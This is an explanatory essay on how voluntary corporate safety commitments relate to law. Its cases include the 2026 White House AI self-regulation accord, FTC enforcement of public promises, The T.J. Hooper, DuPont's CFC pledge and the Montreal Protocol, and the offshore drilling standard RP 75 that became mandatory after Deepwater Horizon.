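# Corporate safety commitments and public policy: when companies lead regulators and when regulators lead companies

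## How company practice becomes law, and how law shapes company practice

A corporate safety commitment is a company's public promise to take a precaution that no law requires, such as testing a product before sale or giving up a dangerous ingredient. Sometimes legislators later make the practice compulsory. Sometimes the company made the promise because it expected a law or hoped to prevent one. These cases are hard to tell apart because in both, the company often announces the practice a few years before the law arrives. The question now arises for artificial intelligence, where companies wrote their own rules for severe risks before any legislature did.

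A promise of this sort is a *voluntary commitment*. "Voluntary" means that no law compelled the promise, though someone in government may have pressured the company to make it. *Self-regulation* is broader and covers any restraint that firms impose on themselves, alone or through an industry body. *Codification* means writing an existing industry practice into binding law.

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of several AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies agreed to put internal controls in place, have an independent outside auditor assess them, and set up board committees to evaluate the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding," but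 it is not legally enforceable, as *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (Hürriyet Daily News) pointed out. The signers also agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

### Three patterns

Commitments and laws can be related in three ways. A company's commitment may cause a law that would otherwise have come later, been weaker, or not passed at all. The law may only require what leading firms already do, in which case those firms carry on as before and the others have to catch up. Or the government may act first, by threatening a law or asking for a commitment, and the company commits in response.

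A single episode can contain more than one of these, as the history of website privacy policies shows. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), by the legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, traces that history. In the mid-1990s almost no US law governed what a website did with its visitors' data. Companies began to post their practices and give visitors some way to opt out, an approach that became known as "notice and choice," partly to persuade policymakers that no further regulation was needed. Only 2 percent of websites had a privacy notice in 1998, but virtually all the popular commercial ones did by 2001. A good part of that increase came from government pressure, in the form of a threat by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to recommend legislation. Lawmakers also began to write the practice into law. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act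 of 1999 required banks and other financial institutions to give customers a privacy policy and an opt-out, and California later required commercial websites to post a privacy policy.

The companies' practice probably shaped the content of the privacy statutes and may have limited their number. Congress passed privacy laws for particular industries and left most data collection alone, which is roughly what the companies had wanted. Using voluntary action to make new regulation less likely or weaker is called *forestalling*, and it is the main reason not to assume that good practice leads to good law.

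It also matters whether government threatened companies with a law or merely asked them to act. The economist Thomas Lyon, writing in the magazine *Regulation* (2003), observed that industries tend to regulate themselves when they face a strong threat of law, whereas US agencies tend to launch voluntary programs when political resistance has removed that threat by blocking anything stronger. In early 1993, for example, the Clinton administration floated several energy taxes, including one on carbon. It gave up by June, and later that year it offered a climate plan made up of subsidies and voluntary programs. Lyon thought such programs gave firms more reason to fight mandatory proposals, because a firm could expect a subsidized voluntary program if the proposal failed. On this account, a promise made at government's request can be a sign that the government was unable to require much.

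### Four legal routes from practice to obligation

A company practice can acquire legal force in four ways, and a legislature need not vote on the practice itself in any of them.

**Custom in negligence cases.** In a negligence case, the court must judge whether the defendant took reasonable care, and usual practice in the trade counts as evidence. Hand (1932), in *The T. J. Hooper*, set the limits of such evidence for American courts. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight in fair weather, ran into a gale off New Jersey the next day, and each lost a barge. Four other tows had put in at the breakwater. The master of the first had a falling barometer and had learned the substance of that morning's radio forecast from Arlington, apparently from another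 source. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had no working receivers, because their owner had supplied none and the private sets on board were out of order.

The cargo owners' difficulty was that only one towing line supplied radios. Learned Hand, the appeals judge, agreed that there was no general custom but still held the tugs liable. He reasoned that common practice is usually a fair guide to prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" and "Courts must in the end say what is required." *The T.J. Hooper*, Whitney's abridgement for economics students, includes the passage. Hand noted that an adequate receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable. He added that, since some operators had thought it necessary, the court could at least say that they were right and the others too slack.

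Under the Second Circuit's decision in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an industry cannot defend itself by pointing out that nobody takes a given precaution, and one firm that does take it supplies evidence against all the others. Courts went on using the rule for decades, and later cases citing the decision include an Ohio train derailment case from 1999 and a New York shipping case from 2000. The drawback is that a court announces what the duty was only after somebody has suffered a loss and sued.

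Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices," which lets the FTC act against a company that breaks a public promise. Under the agency's policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's decisions about the product. Failing to perform promised services can qualify. The agency presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve safety are material, but it generally does not pursue obvious exaggeration or honestly held opinion. A company that advertises "we test every model before release" therefore takes on more legal risk than one that says it cares deeply about safety.

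The FTC brought its first internet privacy case on this basis in 1998, against the web host GeoCities, which settled. As Solove and Hartzog explained, the agency seemed to have nothing to enforce where a company had promised nothing and no special statute covered it, so the safest course for a company was to promise little. They argued, however, that the FTC had outgrown this limit. It had lodged about 170 privacy complaints since 1997. Nearly all ended in settlements, which company lawyers treated like precedents. Over time the agency turned common good practices into a baseline that applied to firms whatever their own policies promised.

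Regulators and state attorneys general are now testing how far this route reaches with AI companies. In January 2024 FTC staff warned firms that sell access to AI models to keep their commitments to customers wherever they had made them, including in promotional material, and noted that earlier orders had forced companies to delete models built on unlawfully obtained data. The agency's plan to investigate OpenAI, Anthropic and others became public one day after the White House accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Two weeks later the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for marketing materials and documents on security incidents and safeguards, according to a source cited in *Scoop* (Curi, 2026). On the same day a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws for allegedly misleading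 users about its chatbot's safety. The FTC's demands gather evidence for a possible lawsuit but do not establish that either company broke a promise.

An agency can make a privately written standard binding by citing it in a rule, a method called **incorporation by reference**. The cited text then has "the force and effect of law," in the words of the Office of the Federal Register, although it never appears in the rule. Town councils do much the same when they adopt, by name, a model building code drafted by a private body. Federal agencies use the method partly to keep their rules short and partly to draw on expertise. A draft report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, ACUS (2011), noted that it lets agencies use material that experts in government and industry have already prepared, and that federal policy favors standards that private bodies have agreed on by consensus.

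Incorporating an industry standard into law by reference has two peculiar effects. First, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), the incorporation covers only the edition that the government approved, so if the industry body revises its standard the next year, the old text remains law until the agency acts. Second, the standards organization may charge for copies, so people may have to pay to read rules that bind them. Petitioners objected to this, and the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2014) records their argument that agencies should at least have to show how they tried to contain the cost.

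Some laws tell regulators to base limits on what the best-performing plants achieve. The US Clean Air Act does this for toxic air pollutants from large sources such as petroleum refineries. According to the EPA's *Setting Emissions Standards for Major Sources of Toxic Air Pollutants*, a new plant must match the top-performing similar plant, and existing plants must do at least as well as the average of the top 12 percent. In an industry of 50 plants, that means the average of the cleanest six. Most of the other 44 would have to improve, and so might one or two of the six.

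The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) bases the first standard on companies' actual performance, so no company needs to have made a pledge. Under the Act, the EPA must then assess the remaining risk within eight years and tighten the limits if public health requires it.

### Political routes

Legislators also have their own reasons to copy company practice. If a firm has already done something at tolerable cost, it is harder to argue that requiring it would ruin the industry, and Lyon thought politicians might find such a demonstration more credible than any lobbying. A second reason is that drafters can borrow definitions and procedures from a practice firms already follow, as Congress did with notice and choice.

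Firms that already comply may also support the law. The aluminum maker Alcoa had cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5 percent against a 1990 benchmark when it decided to testify for mandatory climate legislation, and it wanted any allocation of emission permits to count past reductions. Economists call it *raising rivals' costs* when a firm supports a rule because it burdens competitors more than itself. This motive does not make the rule bad, but it makes the company's support weak evidence that the rule is in the public interest.

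Voluntary safety practices can also prevent regulation instead of leading to it. After the 1984 chemical leak at Bhopal, India, the US chemical industry created a joint safety program, Responsible Care, in part to forestall government intervention. An industry acting together can convince politicians that it is handling the problem, while a single firm is more likely to show them what they could require of everyone. Economists have built formal models of when each effect is stronger.

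### Four tests of direction

Since the same sequence of events fits all three patterns, each case needs some further questions.

1. *Who moved first?* The relevant date on the government side is the first official report, bill or threat, which may come long before the statute. Congress required privacy policies of banks in 1999, after many websites had posted them. But notice and choice descends from principles that a US government department published in 1973.
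2. *Whose wording did the law use?* Borrowed definitions and procedures show where the text came from. They say little about why the legislature acted at all.
3. *Who opposed the law?* If firms fight a bill that would oblige them to do what they already promised, they probably meant the promise to forestall it. Support from firms that comply and opposition from those that do not suggests raising rivals' costs. If nobody in the industry minds, the law may be recording existing practice.
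4. *Did the law ask for more than leading firms already did?* If it did not, it mostly recorded their practice, though it may still bind the stragglers and stop the leaders from backsliding. If it did, something other than company practice supplied the extra demand.

The first test is the easiest to apply and the most likely to mislead. An accident or a scientific finding can prompt both a company and a legislature to act, and the company will usually act first because a board can decide in a week. Companies also act on laws they see coming. Lyon described multinationals that were preparing to comply with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, in the countries that had signed it, and hoped for a head start if the United States ever followed. Their emissions cuts came before any US law but were partly a response to law elsewhere. Selection is also a problem, because the pledges people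 remember are often those that a law happened to follow.

Better evidence that a company's commitment led to a law would be a bill that stalled before the commitment and advanced after it, legislators who cited the company's practice when explaining their votes, or a comparable state or industry where no firm took the lead and no law followed. Such evidence is rarely complete. *The T. J. Hooper* is unusually clear on this point because judges, unlike legislatures, have to give reasons. Hand wrote that the tugs were at fault partly because other operators used radio.

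## DuPont and the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals

In the mid-1970s the American chemical company DuPont promised to stop making one of its best-known products if evidence showed that it was dangerous. In 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop, and in 1990 governments agreed to end production worldwide. Although DuPont's announcement came before that agreement, the company had spent most of the years since its promise fighting regulation, and US regulators had acted well before it did.

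### The pledge and the aerosol ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are nontoxic, nonflammable compounds that manufacturers used as refrigerants, aerosol propellants, solvents and foam-blowing agents. DuPont sold them as Freon and held more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs drift intact into the stratosphere, where they break down and release chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Since the ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, a thinner layer would mean more skin cancer.

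This was still a theory, and DuPont argued that it was too weak to justify regulation. The company asked Congress and the agencies to wait two or three years while producers paid for research. Smith (1998), in a study of the company's ethics, gives two versions of the promise DuPont made along with this request. In advertisements, DuPont's chairman said the company was "prepared to stop production" if "reputable evidence" showed that some of these compounds endangered health by depleting ozone. In testimony to Congress, the condition was "credible scientific data" showing a threat to health.

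The promise did not win DuPont the delay it sought. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), the most detailed account of DuPont's strategy, describes how fast events moved in 1975. A federal task force recommended restrictions if the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the danger, legislators in a dozen states introduced bills, and Oregon banned CFC aerosols. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFC propellants, and other companies followed. The academy reported in September 1976 that CFCs deplete ozone, and that December the head of the EPA opened the first public meeting on ending nonessential aerosol uses (Train, 1976, *Statement at a Public Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*). The federal ban came in 1978.

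DuPont lost about a third of its CFC business, by Smith's figures. Most European governments rejected the American approach, so the British company ICI and the French company Atochem kept selling CFCs for aerosols at home. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that US producers lost a fifth of the world market. From then on DuPont had a commercial reason to insist that any further limits apply to everyone.

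### Opposition, then support for a treaty

In 1980 the EPA proposed extending the rules on CFCs beyond aerosols and eventually banning the chemicals. DuPont helped found a lobby against the plan, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which united the few producers with the many businesses that used their product. The journalist Linden (1993), in *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield*, considered this a masterstroke, because small firms in every congressional district had more influence than a handful of chemical companies. One senator remembered "a parade of CFC users" coming to warn him about their refrigeration businesses.

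The threat of regulation then faded. The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, had little interest in new rules, and the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of eventual ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent. DuPont nearly stopped its research on substitutes. By then it had spent $15 million on them, according to Linden, or about $70 million, according to Falkner (2005) in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*.

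The reassuring forecasts assumed that CFC production would stay flat, and DuPont's representatives repeatedly told scientists at meetings that the market was mature. But output grew by about 7 percent a year after the 1982 recession. When the atmospheric chemist Ralph Cicerone said in a 1984 talk that the market was expanding, a DuPont manager called his figures scandalously wrong. DuPont officials told Linden that they had not known about the growth until 1986. Robert Watson, a NASA scientist who had believed the company, concluded that it had lied.

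In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was collapsing every spring, a loss far larger and faster than anyone had predicted. The next year two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, modeled continued growth in CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. The EPA was saying publicly that only an immediate cut of 85 percent would stop chlorine from accumulating. Steed and the director of the Alliance thought that strict US regulation would come unless the industry acted to prevent it.

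In September 1986 DuPont published a statement in favor of an international agreement. It still saw no immediate danger at current emission levels, but it concluded that "it now would be prudent to limit worldwide emissions of CFCs." It also disclosed that substitutes could be on sale in about five years if there were incentives, which neither the market nor regulators had so far provided. DuPont was in effect saying that it could solve the problem if governments made its customers pay for the solution, which was an odd position for a regulated company.

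DuPont wanted a limit on growth and a transition of 20 to 30 years. American negotiators first proposed a 95 percent cut but retreated to 50 percent under pressure from senior officials at home, according to a chronology kept by NJIT, a university in New Jersey. On September 16, 1987, governments signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, which froze production and consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels. It required each country to cut both to 80 percent of its 1986 level from July 1993 and to 50 percent for 1998. Halons, a related group used in fire extinguishers, faced only a freeze.

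### February and March 1988

US senators Robert Stafford, Max Baucus and Dave Durenberger wrote to DuPont on February 22, 1988, challenging it to keep its 1970s promise. Richard Heckert, by then the chairman, replied on March 4. He repeated the pledge but added that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*.

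Eleven days later the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists NASA had assembled, published its review of the measurements. Ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent since 1969, and by up to 6 percent in winter. Earlier models had predicted that such losses were still decades away. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed then advised the head of the Freon division that CFC production would have to stop almost completely if the stratosphere was to recover, and senior managers accepted the advice in less than a week.

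DuPont announced the decision on March 24, nine days after the panel's report and twenty days after Heckert's refusal. It now aimed to stop making the most harmful CFCs entirely, through "an orderly transition," and urged other producers to do the same. It gave no date for ending production but hoped to have refrigeration substitutes within five years. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that, by the company's own analysis, ozone destruction would more than double over the next century under the Montreal terms.

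According to the same article, bills that went further than the Montreal Protocol were pending in Congress at the time of the announcement, and Baucus had scheduled hearings for the following week. The article also said the senators' letter had embarrassed DuPont, which was proud of its environmental reputation. DuPont said the letter had no influence on its decision, but when its officials visited senators to explain the new policy, they left out Stafford, who had instigated the letter.

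### The London amendments

In June 1990 the parties to the Protocol met in London and replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out. Consumption and production of the main CFCs had to fall to half of the 1986 level in 1995, to 15 percent in 1997 and to zero in 2000. The parties also agreed to phase out halons by 2000 and, for the first time, to control two solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. Richer countries agreed to pay into a fund to help poorer ones switch to alternatives.

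Governments treated hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) much more leniently. These chemicals are closely related to CFCs but do less harm to ozone, and DuPont and others planned to sell them as replacements. The parties made only a nonbinding request that HCFC use end by 2040, or by 2020 if possible. They also rejected a proposal to make companies license their substitute technology to developing countries.

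### The pledge as an if-then commitment

DuPont had made what people in AI policy now call an *if-then commitment*, a promise to apply a safeguard, or to stop, once a stated condition holds. AI companies have since made similar promises about dangerous capabilities in their models. DuPont left the decision about whether its condition had been met almost entirely to itself. It named no outside body to judge the evidence and no amount of ozone loss that would count, and words such as "reputable" and "credible" let it reject evidence it found unconvincing. Linden wrote that the company set a tough standard. He reported that a DuPont scientist was still arguing in print in 1982 that CFCs were short-lived, although the company's own scientists later agreed that the question had been largely settled in the 1970s.

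Heckert's letter of March 4 shows how such a condition can shift. He restated the pledge as a commitment to stop making CFCs "if their use poses a threat to health," but then answered whether the evidence called for dramatic cuts. That is a different question, because a chemical can pose a threat to health long before its maker agrees that the threat justifies such cuts. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by Greenpeace, reproduces the passage.

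After the Ozone Trends Panel reported its findings, the judgment was no longer entirely DuPont's. DuPont had not appointed the panel and could not easily dismiss its findings, since one of the company's scientists had helped write them. The pledge was also on record in advertisements and congressional testimony, where a senator could find it thirteen years later. Nobody could sue to enforce it, but by ignoring it DuPont risked its reputation and the goodwill of legislators who were drafting bills about its product. One vice-president also warned colleagues that a competitor might announce a withdrawal first and take the credit.

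It helped that keeping the promise had come to cost DuPont little. CFC sales of $600 million a year were about 2 percent of its total sales, and the margins were poor.

The "then" half of DuPont's promise was also vague, because the company had never said how quickly it would stop making CFCs. It was still making them in 1995, and Smith considered that a broken promise. DuPont argued that customers and governments still needed CFCs, which was true for the final year. The company had planned to stop in 1994, but American carmakers feared a shortage of coolant for 140 million existing cars, and the US government asked DuPont to continue for another year.

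### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont's motives are still disputed, and in June 2026 the business school INSEAD (2026) published a teaching case on why the company did not act in the 1970s.

DuPont attributes its decision to the science. McFarland (2007), in *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D*, told Congress that the company committed "voluntarily and unilaterally" to a phase-out because of the panel's report, more than two years before governments did. Another DuPont manager testified that nobody raised the financial effects during the week of the decision. The timing supports this account, since regulatory pressure and the prospects for substitutes were much the same on March 4 as on March 24, and the report was the main thing that had changed. Falkner, a scholar of international relations, objected that the report was not conclusive and did not dictate any particular policy. DuPont could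 have kept defending the Montreal terms as a reasonable compromise, as most of the industries that used CFCs did. In his view, the company saw where the science was heading and chose to act early.

Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on profit and the threat of US regulation, and they dated DuPont's real decision to 1986. CFCs had become a low-margin commodity. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies would have the skill and capital to make them. Customers would not pay such prices while CFCs were available, so the new market depended on government restrictions. *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, later quoted a DuPont manager as saying that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle."

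By Smith's chronology, DuPont's CFC patents had expired in the 1940s, which rules out a common variant of the profit story, that the company abandoned CFCs because its patents were running out. DuPont also did not behave like a company sure of a windfall. Its research spending on substitutes stayed below half the company's usual rate until 1988, after the treaty was signed. It did not raise CFC prices when supply tightened, because it wanted to keep its customers for the replacements. Congress later taxed some of the extra profit, and electronics firms, the most profitable part of the remaining CFC business, switched to water-based cleaning instead of waiting for a DuPont product.

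The threat of US regulation was real in 1986 and 1987, and government papers from the treaty talks treat domestic rules as likely whatever happened abroad. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Questions to Be Raised At DPC Meeting* (1987) asked whether the treaty would take effect "within the timeframe we expect for EPA regulation." Two months later, *Stratospheric Ozone Status*, by the White House official Bledsoe (1987), listed among the options domestic controls "in lieu of or in addition to" an international agreement. DuPont preferred a treaty weakened by compromise to a faster American phase-out, so it supported the Montreal Protocol partly to forestall stricter US rules.

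That threat may help explain why DuPont wanted uniform world rules. DuPont knew from the aerosol ban what it meant to be regulated alone, and in its 1986 statement it cited "trade and economic equity questions" as a reason for countries to cooperate. Maxwell and Briscoe found that its support for the Protocol depended on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage.

These explanations are more compatible than they seem because they apply to different decisions. Profit, the threat of regulation and the desire for rules that also bound its competitors explain why DuPont asked for limits in 1986, but not why it refused a phase-out on March 4, 1988, and accepted one three weeks later. The panel's report best explains that change, although a company with no substitutes in prospect might well have read the same report and still refused.

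### Applying the four tests

Whether DuPont or regulators acted first depends on the step. On aerosols, regulators, state legislators and DuPont's own customers all acted before DuPont. The EPA had raised the idea of a total phase-out in 1980, and American negotiators had come close to it in December 1986. By March 1988, however, official US policy was a 50 percent cut, and DuPont went further. That September, the head of the EPA said for the first time that countries must go beyond the Montreal Protocol, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). The European Community and President George H. W. Bush endorsed a phase-out by 2000 in 1989.

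Governments had no company practice on which to base the wording, since DuPont was still making CFCs, but they did use industry's estimate of what was feasible. Falkner pointed out that the United Nations recruited industry experts to the technology panel that advised the London negotiators, and that in 1989 this panel judged a cut of more than 95 percent possible by 2000. The major producers had already committed to an eventual phase-out. The lenient treatment of HCFCs also followed what producers had asked for.

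Atochem resisted the treaty until the end of the Montreal talks, and the Alliance's members felt betrayed by DuPont's 1988 announcement. DuPont itself opposed a faster phase-out. In January 1990 it said that a phase-out by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption," in testimony quoted by the advocacy site Cry Wolf Project. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that DuPont adopted 1996 as its own date in October 1991, after new evidence that ozone loss was accelerating. DuPont also fought limits on HCFCs. It therefore supported rules that matched its product plans. Small producers could not easily make the substitutes, so DuPont may have supported the rules partly because they would raise its rivals' costs.

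Legal requirements repeatedly went further than DuPont had offered. The Montreal Protocol required a cut where the company had proposed a cap, the London revisions to the protocol set the phaseout date that DuPont's 1988 announcement had lacked, and Congress later passed a law that would eventually ban the most widely used HCFC. These rules did not codify what leading firms were already doing.

*The Green Spiral*, by the political scientist Kelsey (2014), offers a better description, in which policy and industry each led the other to go further. The modest Montreal cuts led some producers to invest in substitutes. Those producers then had an interest in stricter rules, which made it easier for their governments to support them. By the time of the London talks, the chief American negotiator understood that DuPont had spent nearly $250 million on substitutes.

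Her comparison of countries is the closest thing to a control group in this case. Britain opposed strong controls at Montreal, but ICI then invested heavily in a substitute that does not harm ozone, and by 1990 Britain favored a phase-out. In France, Atochem invested little, and the government held back. West Germany does not fit the pattern, because its government turned against CFCs in 1986, under pressure from the green movement, before the country's largest producer, Hoechst, accepted a phase-out. Hoechst did so only in December 1988, after a parliamentary commission had called for a 95 percent cut.

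## Offshore drilling: a voluntary safety standard made compulsory after a disaster

In 1993 the American oil industry published a standard, which regulators had helped write, for managing safety at offshore wells and platforms. For the next 17 years each company decided for itself whether to follow it. In October 2010, less than six months after a blowout killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico, the US government made the entire standard compulsory. Unlike the negotiators of the ozone treaty, who had no company practice to copy, the offshore regulators had a finished text for 17 years before they required companies to follow it.

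### Recommended Practice 75

The standard began as an alternative to regulation. According to the regulator's own account in *Historical Information*, an expert panel called the Marine Board had found a "compliance mentality" among offshore companies: they met specific rules but were poor at spotting other dangers. In 1991 the regulator, then the Interior Department's Minerals Management Service (MMS), outlined a broader approach. Many respondents asked it to hold off on rules and let the industry develop a voluntary program.

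The American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association that writes technical standards and lobbies for the industry, published the first edition of Recommended Practice 75 (RP 75) in May 1993. The 28-page document was titled *Recommended Practices for Development of a Safety and Environmental Management Program* (API, 1993). The Offshore Operators Committee and API (2009) later reminded the government that MMS, the Coast Guard and several other trade associations had helped to develop it.

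RP 75 describes a set of procedures by which an operator, the company running an offshore lease, finds and controls hazards. Four of its 13 sections became the center of the later dispute:

- **Hazards analysis:** the operator works out what could go wrong at each facility and how to make it less likely or less harmful.
- **Management of change:** it reviews the risks before altering equipment, procedures or key staff.
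- **Operating procedures:** it writes down how to run the facility safely.
- **Mechanical integrity:** it makes sure that critical equipment is fit for its purpose, through testing, inspection and maintenance.

The other sections cover general management duties, safety information, safe work practices, training, checks before startup, emergency response, accident investigation, audits and records. RP 75 mostly calls for companies to have procedures and leaves the content to them.

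The best figures on adoption come from the preamble to the 2010 regulation, *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf*, issued by BOEMRE, the short-lived successor to MMS. In 1998, operators accounting for 98 percent of offshore production reported having a program. By 2006 that share had fallen to about 60 percent. In 2009, 54 percent of operators had a program, and some of those had left out parts of RP 75. The 2009 figure counts companies, not production, so it does not show a further fall, but the National Academies also concluded that the number of companies following the standard had declined.

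Much less is known about how well companies followed the standard. The Offshore Operators Committee surveyed winners and finalists of past safety awards and found that their programs differed widely. The committee and API conceded that many operators had "very little in the way of a written plan," but said these operators carried out many of the steps anyway.

The industry's main evidence that the voluntary approach worked was a fall of more than 80 percent in the offshore injury rate between 1996 and 2008. This is weak evidence, because the rate kept falling while adoption of RP 75 shrank. Injury rates are also a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophe. BP reported that injuries and spills fell by about 75 percent after 1999, but in that period an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill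 and Offshore Drilling, 2011) makes this point and adds that from 2004 to 2009 the fatality rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in US waters than in European ones, where many of the same companies operated.

### The 2009 proposal and the companies' objections

For years MMS promoted RP 75 through workshops and letters but did not require it. The Offshore Operators Committee and API recalled the agency saying at a 2003 meeting that it saw no need for a mandate. But in 2010 the agency maintained that it had been telling the industry since 1993 that a rule was needed. If both accounts are right, companies had good reason not to take the threat of a rule very seriously.

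In May 2006 MMS asked for comments on several options, including a requirement to follow all of RP 75. On June 17, 2009, MMS (2009) proposed to require only the four elements listed above. It had reviewed 33 major accident investigations, 1,443 incident analyses and 3,132 violations, and concluded that a failure in one or more of the four contributed to most accidents.

Most commenters wanted the program to stay voluntary. Morrison (2009), BP's vice president in charge of Gulf production, wrote that the company's internal management system already included everything MMS had proposed. BP supported such systems but not "extensive, prescriptive regulations." It wanted operators to schedule their own audits according to risk, and it objected to sending MMS a report within 30 days of every audit. It also asked MMS to delete the section on choosing contractors, because existing rules already covered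 contractor competence.

The Offshore Operators Committee and API argued in a joint letter that most accidents resulted from human error, which they doubted a mandate could cure. They also objected that MMS had reworded RP 75, which would force companies with working programs to rewrite them and so punish the firms that had volunteered. They warned that compulsory programs often "become paperwork exercises." Fourteen of the 33 major accidents involved a loss of well control, and the associations could not see how a compulsory program would have prevented them. ExxonMobil complained that the proposal was stricter than RP 75, in a letter quoted in the Cry Wolf Project's *ExxonMobil Production's public comment letter to the Mineral Management Service*.

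As a fallback, BP and the associations suggested that if MMS insisted on a rule, it could add a paragraph to its existing regulations requiring a program "in accordance with" RP 75. Their two letters contained almost the same draft of this paragraph. A week after the blowout, in *Straight Talk about Safety Rules* (API, 2010), API denied having stopped MMS from issuing new rules and said its concern had been the rewriting of RP 75. That was true but incomplete, because the joint letter had also stated that there was "no compelling reason for MMS to mandate such programs," and its first suggestion was to keep them voluntary.

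Some of the opposition is hard to explain by cost. The commission pointed out that many Gulf operators already worked under compulsory safety management systems in the North Sea and Canada. They knew how to comply, but in the United States they preferred not to answer to the government for their compliance.

### The blowout and the rules of 2010 and 2013

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst from BP's Macondo well and exploded on the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon*. Eleven men died, and the spill was the largest ever in US waters. The commission blamed a series of decisions by BP, Transocean (which owned the rig) and Halliburton (the cement contractor), and poor communication about risk by the three companies' staff. Halliburton's cement, for example, had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests, and its managers apparently let the job proceed before they had a good result. Seven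 months before the explosion, BP had told MMS that its management system contained every element in the proposed rule.

Elizabeth Birnbaum, the former head of MMS, told the commission that the agency was already finalizing the rule when the well blew out, the Lincoln Daily News (2010) reported. The final rule, published on October 15, 2010, widened the scope by incorporating all 13 sections of RP 75 by reference. BOEMRE explained that several commenters had asked for the whole standard and that a 1996 law directed agencies to use private standards where possible.

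The government thus adopted something close to the industry's fallback but kept much of what the industry disliked. Operators had to analyze the hazards of individual tasks, check their contractors' safety practices, and send the agency their audit results and annual safety data. They had until November 15, 2011, to put a program in place and two more years to submit their first audit, according to the *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS) Fact Sheet*.

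A second rule took effect in June 2013. It added four elements missing from RP 75: workers' authority to stop dangerous work, a clear statement of who has final authority on a facility, a plan for involving employees, and a way to report unsafe conditions. The 2010 rule had let operators use their own qualified staff to conduct audits, but from June 2015 they had to hire an accredited outside firm. This is a form of third-party evaluation, as the term is used in AI policy, although an industry body, the Center for Offshore Safety, accredits the auditors. Offshore's *SEMS, safety audits loom large after recent government mandates* describes how the center reviews auditors' methods and watches them at work before accrediting them.

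### A ready text and a missing majority

RP 75 made the government's response much faster. MMS had taken three years to get from its first notice to a proposal covering four elements, but its successor, BOEMRE, issued a rule covering all 13 within six months of the blowout. RP 75 also made the rule easier to defend. BOEMRE estimated no start-up cost for the most active operators, since all of them already had programs. A moderately active operator starting from nothing would pay about $365,000, and a small one $147,000. Much of the rule therefore required what the leading firms already did, and the new burden for them was the reporting and the audits.

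Having a good text in RP 75 was not enough to get a law passed. Britain adopted a compulsory system, the "safety case," after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988 and killed 167 people. The United States adopted a compulsory system almost two decades after Britain did. American regulators had RP 75 for most of that time, but there had been no comparable disaster in U.S. waters. The legal scholar Weaver, summarizing the commission's history, described an underfunded agency that could not overcome the view that regulation was a nuisance, especially while no large spills occurred.

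Birnbaum's testimony suggests that the agency might have issued some rule even without the disaster. That rule would probably have been narrower, and even a narrower rule is uncertain because the agency had already left the matter unresolved for 16 years.

### Did the compulsory version improve safety?

Under the mandate, the companies that had not adopted the standard voluntarily did so. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) took over safety regulation in 2011. It received audit reports from 96 percent of the companies operating offshore in the first round, from 2012 to 2014, and from all of them in the next two rounds, according to *SEMS successes, challenges and recommendations* (BSEE, 2020).

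The programs improved and then stopped improving. In the second round, 41 percent of the deficiencies that auditors found concerned missing or badly designed procedures. The share fell to 26 percent in the third round and was 27 percent in the fourth, which ran from late 2020 to late 2023. BSEE (2024) called this "stalled progress" and noted that measures of safety performance had leveled off and occasionally worsened. Many of the companies' fixes were superficial, such as correcting a document or restocking protective gear. Although the disaster had happened on a drilling rig, the typical rig in operation had not been audited in several years, if ever.

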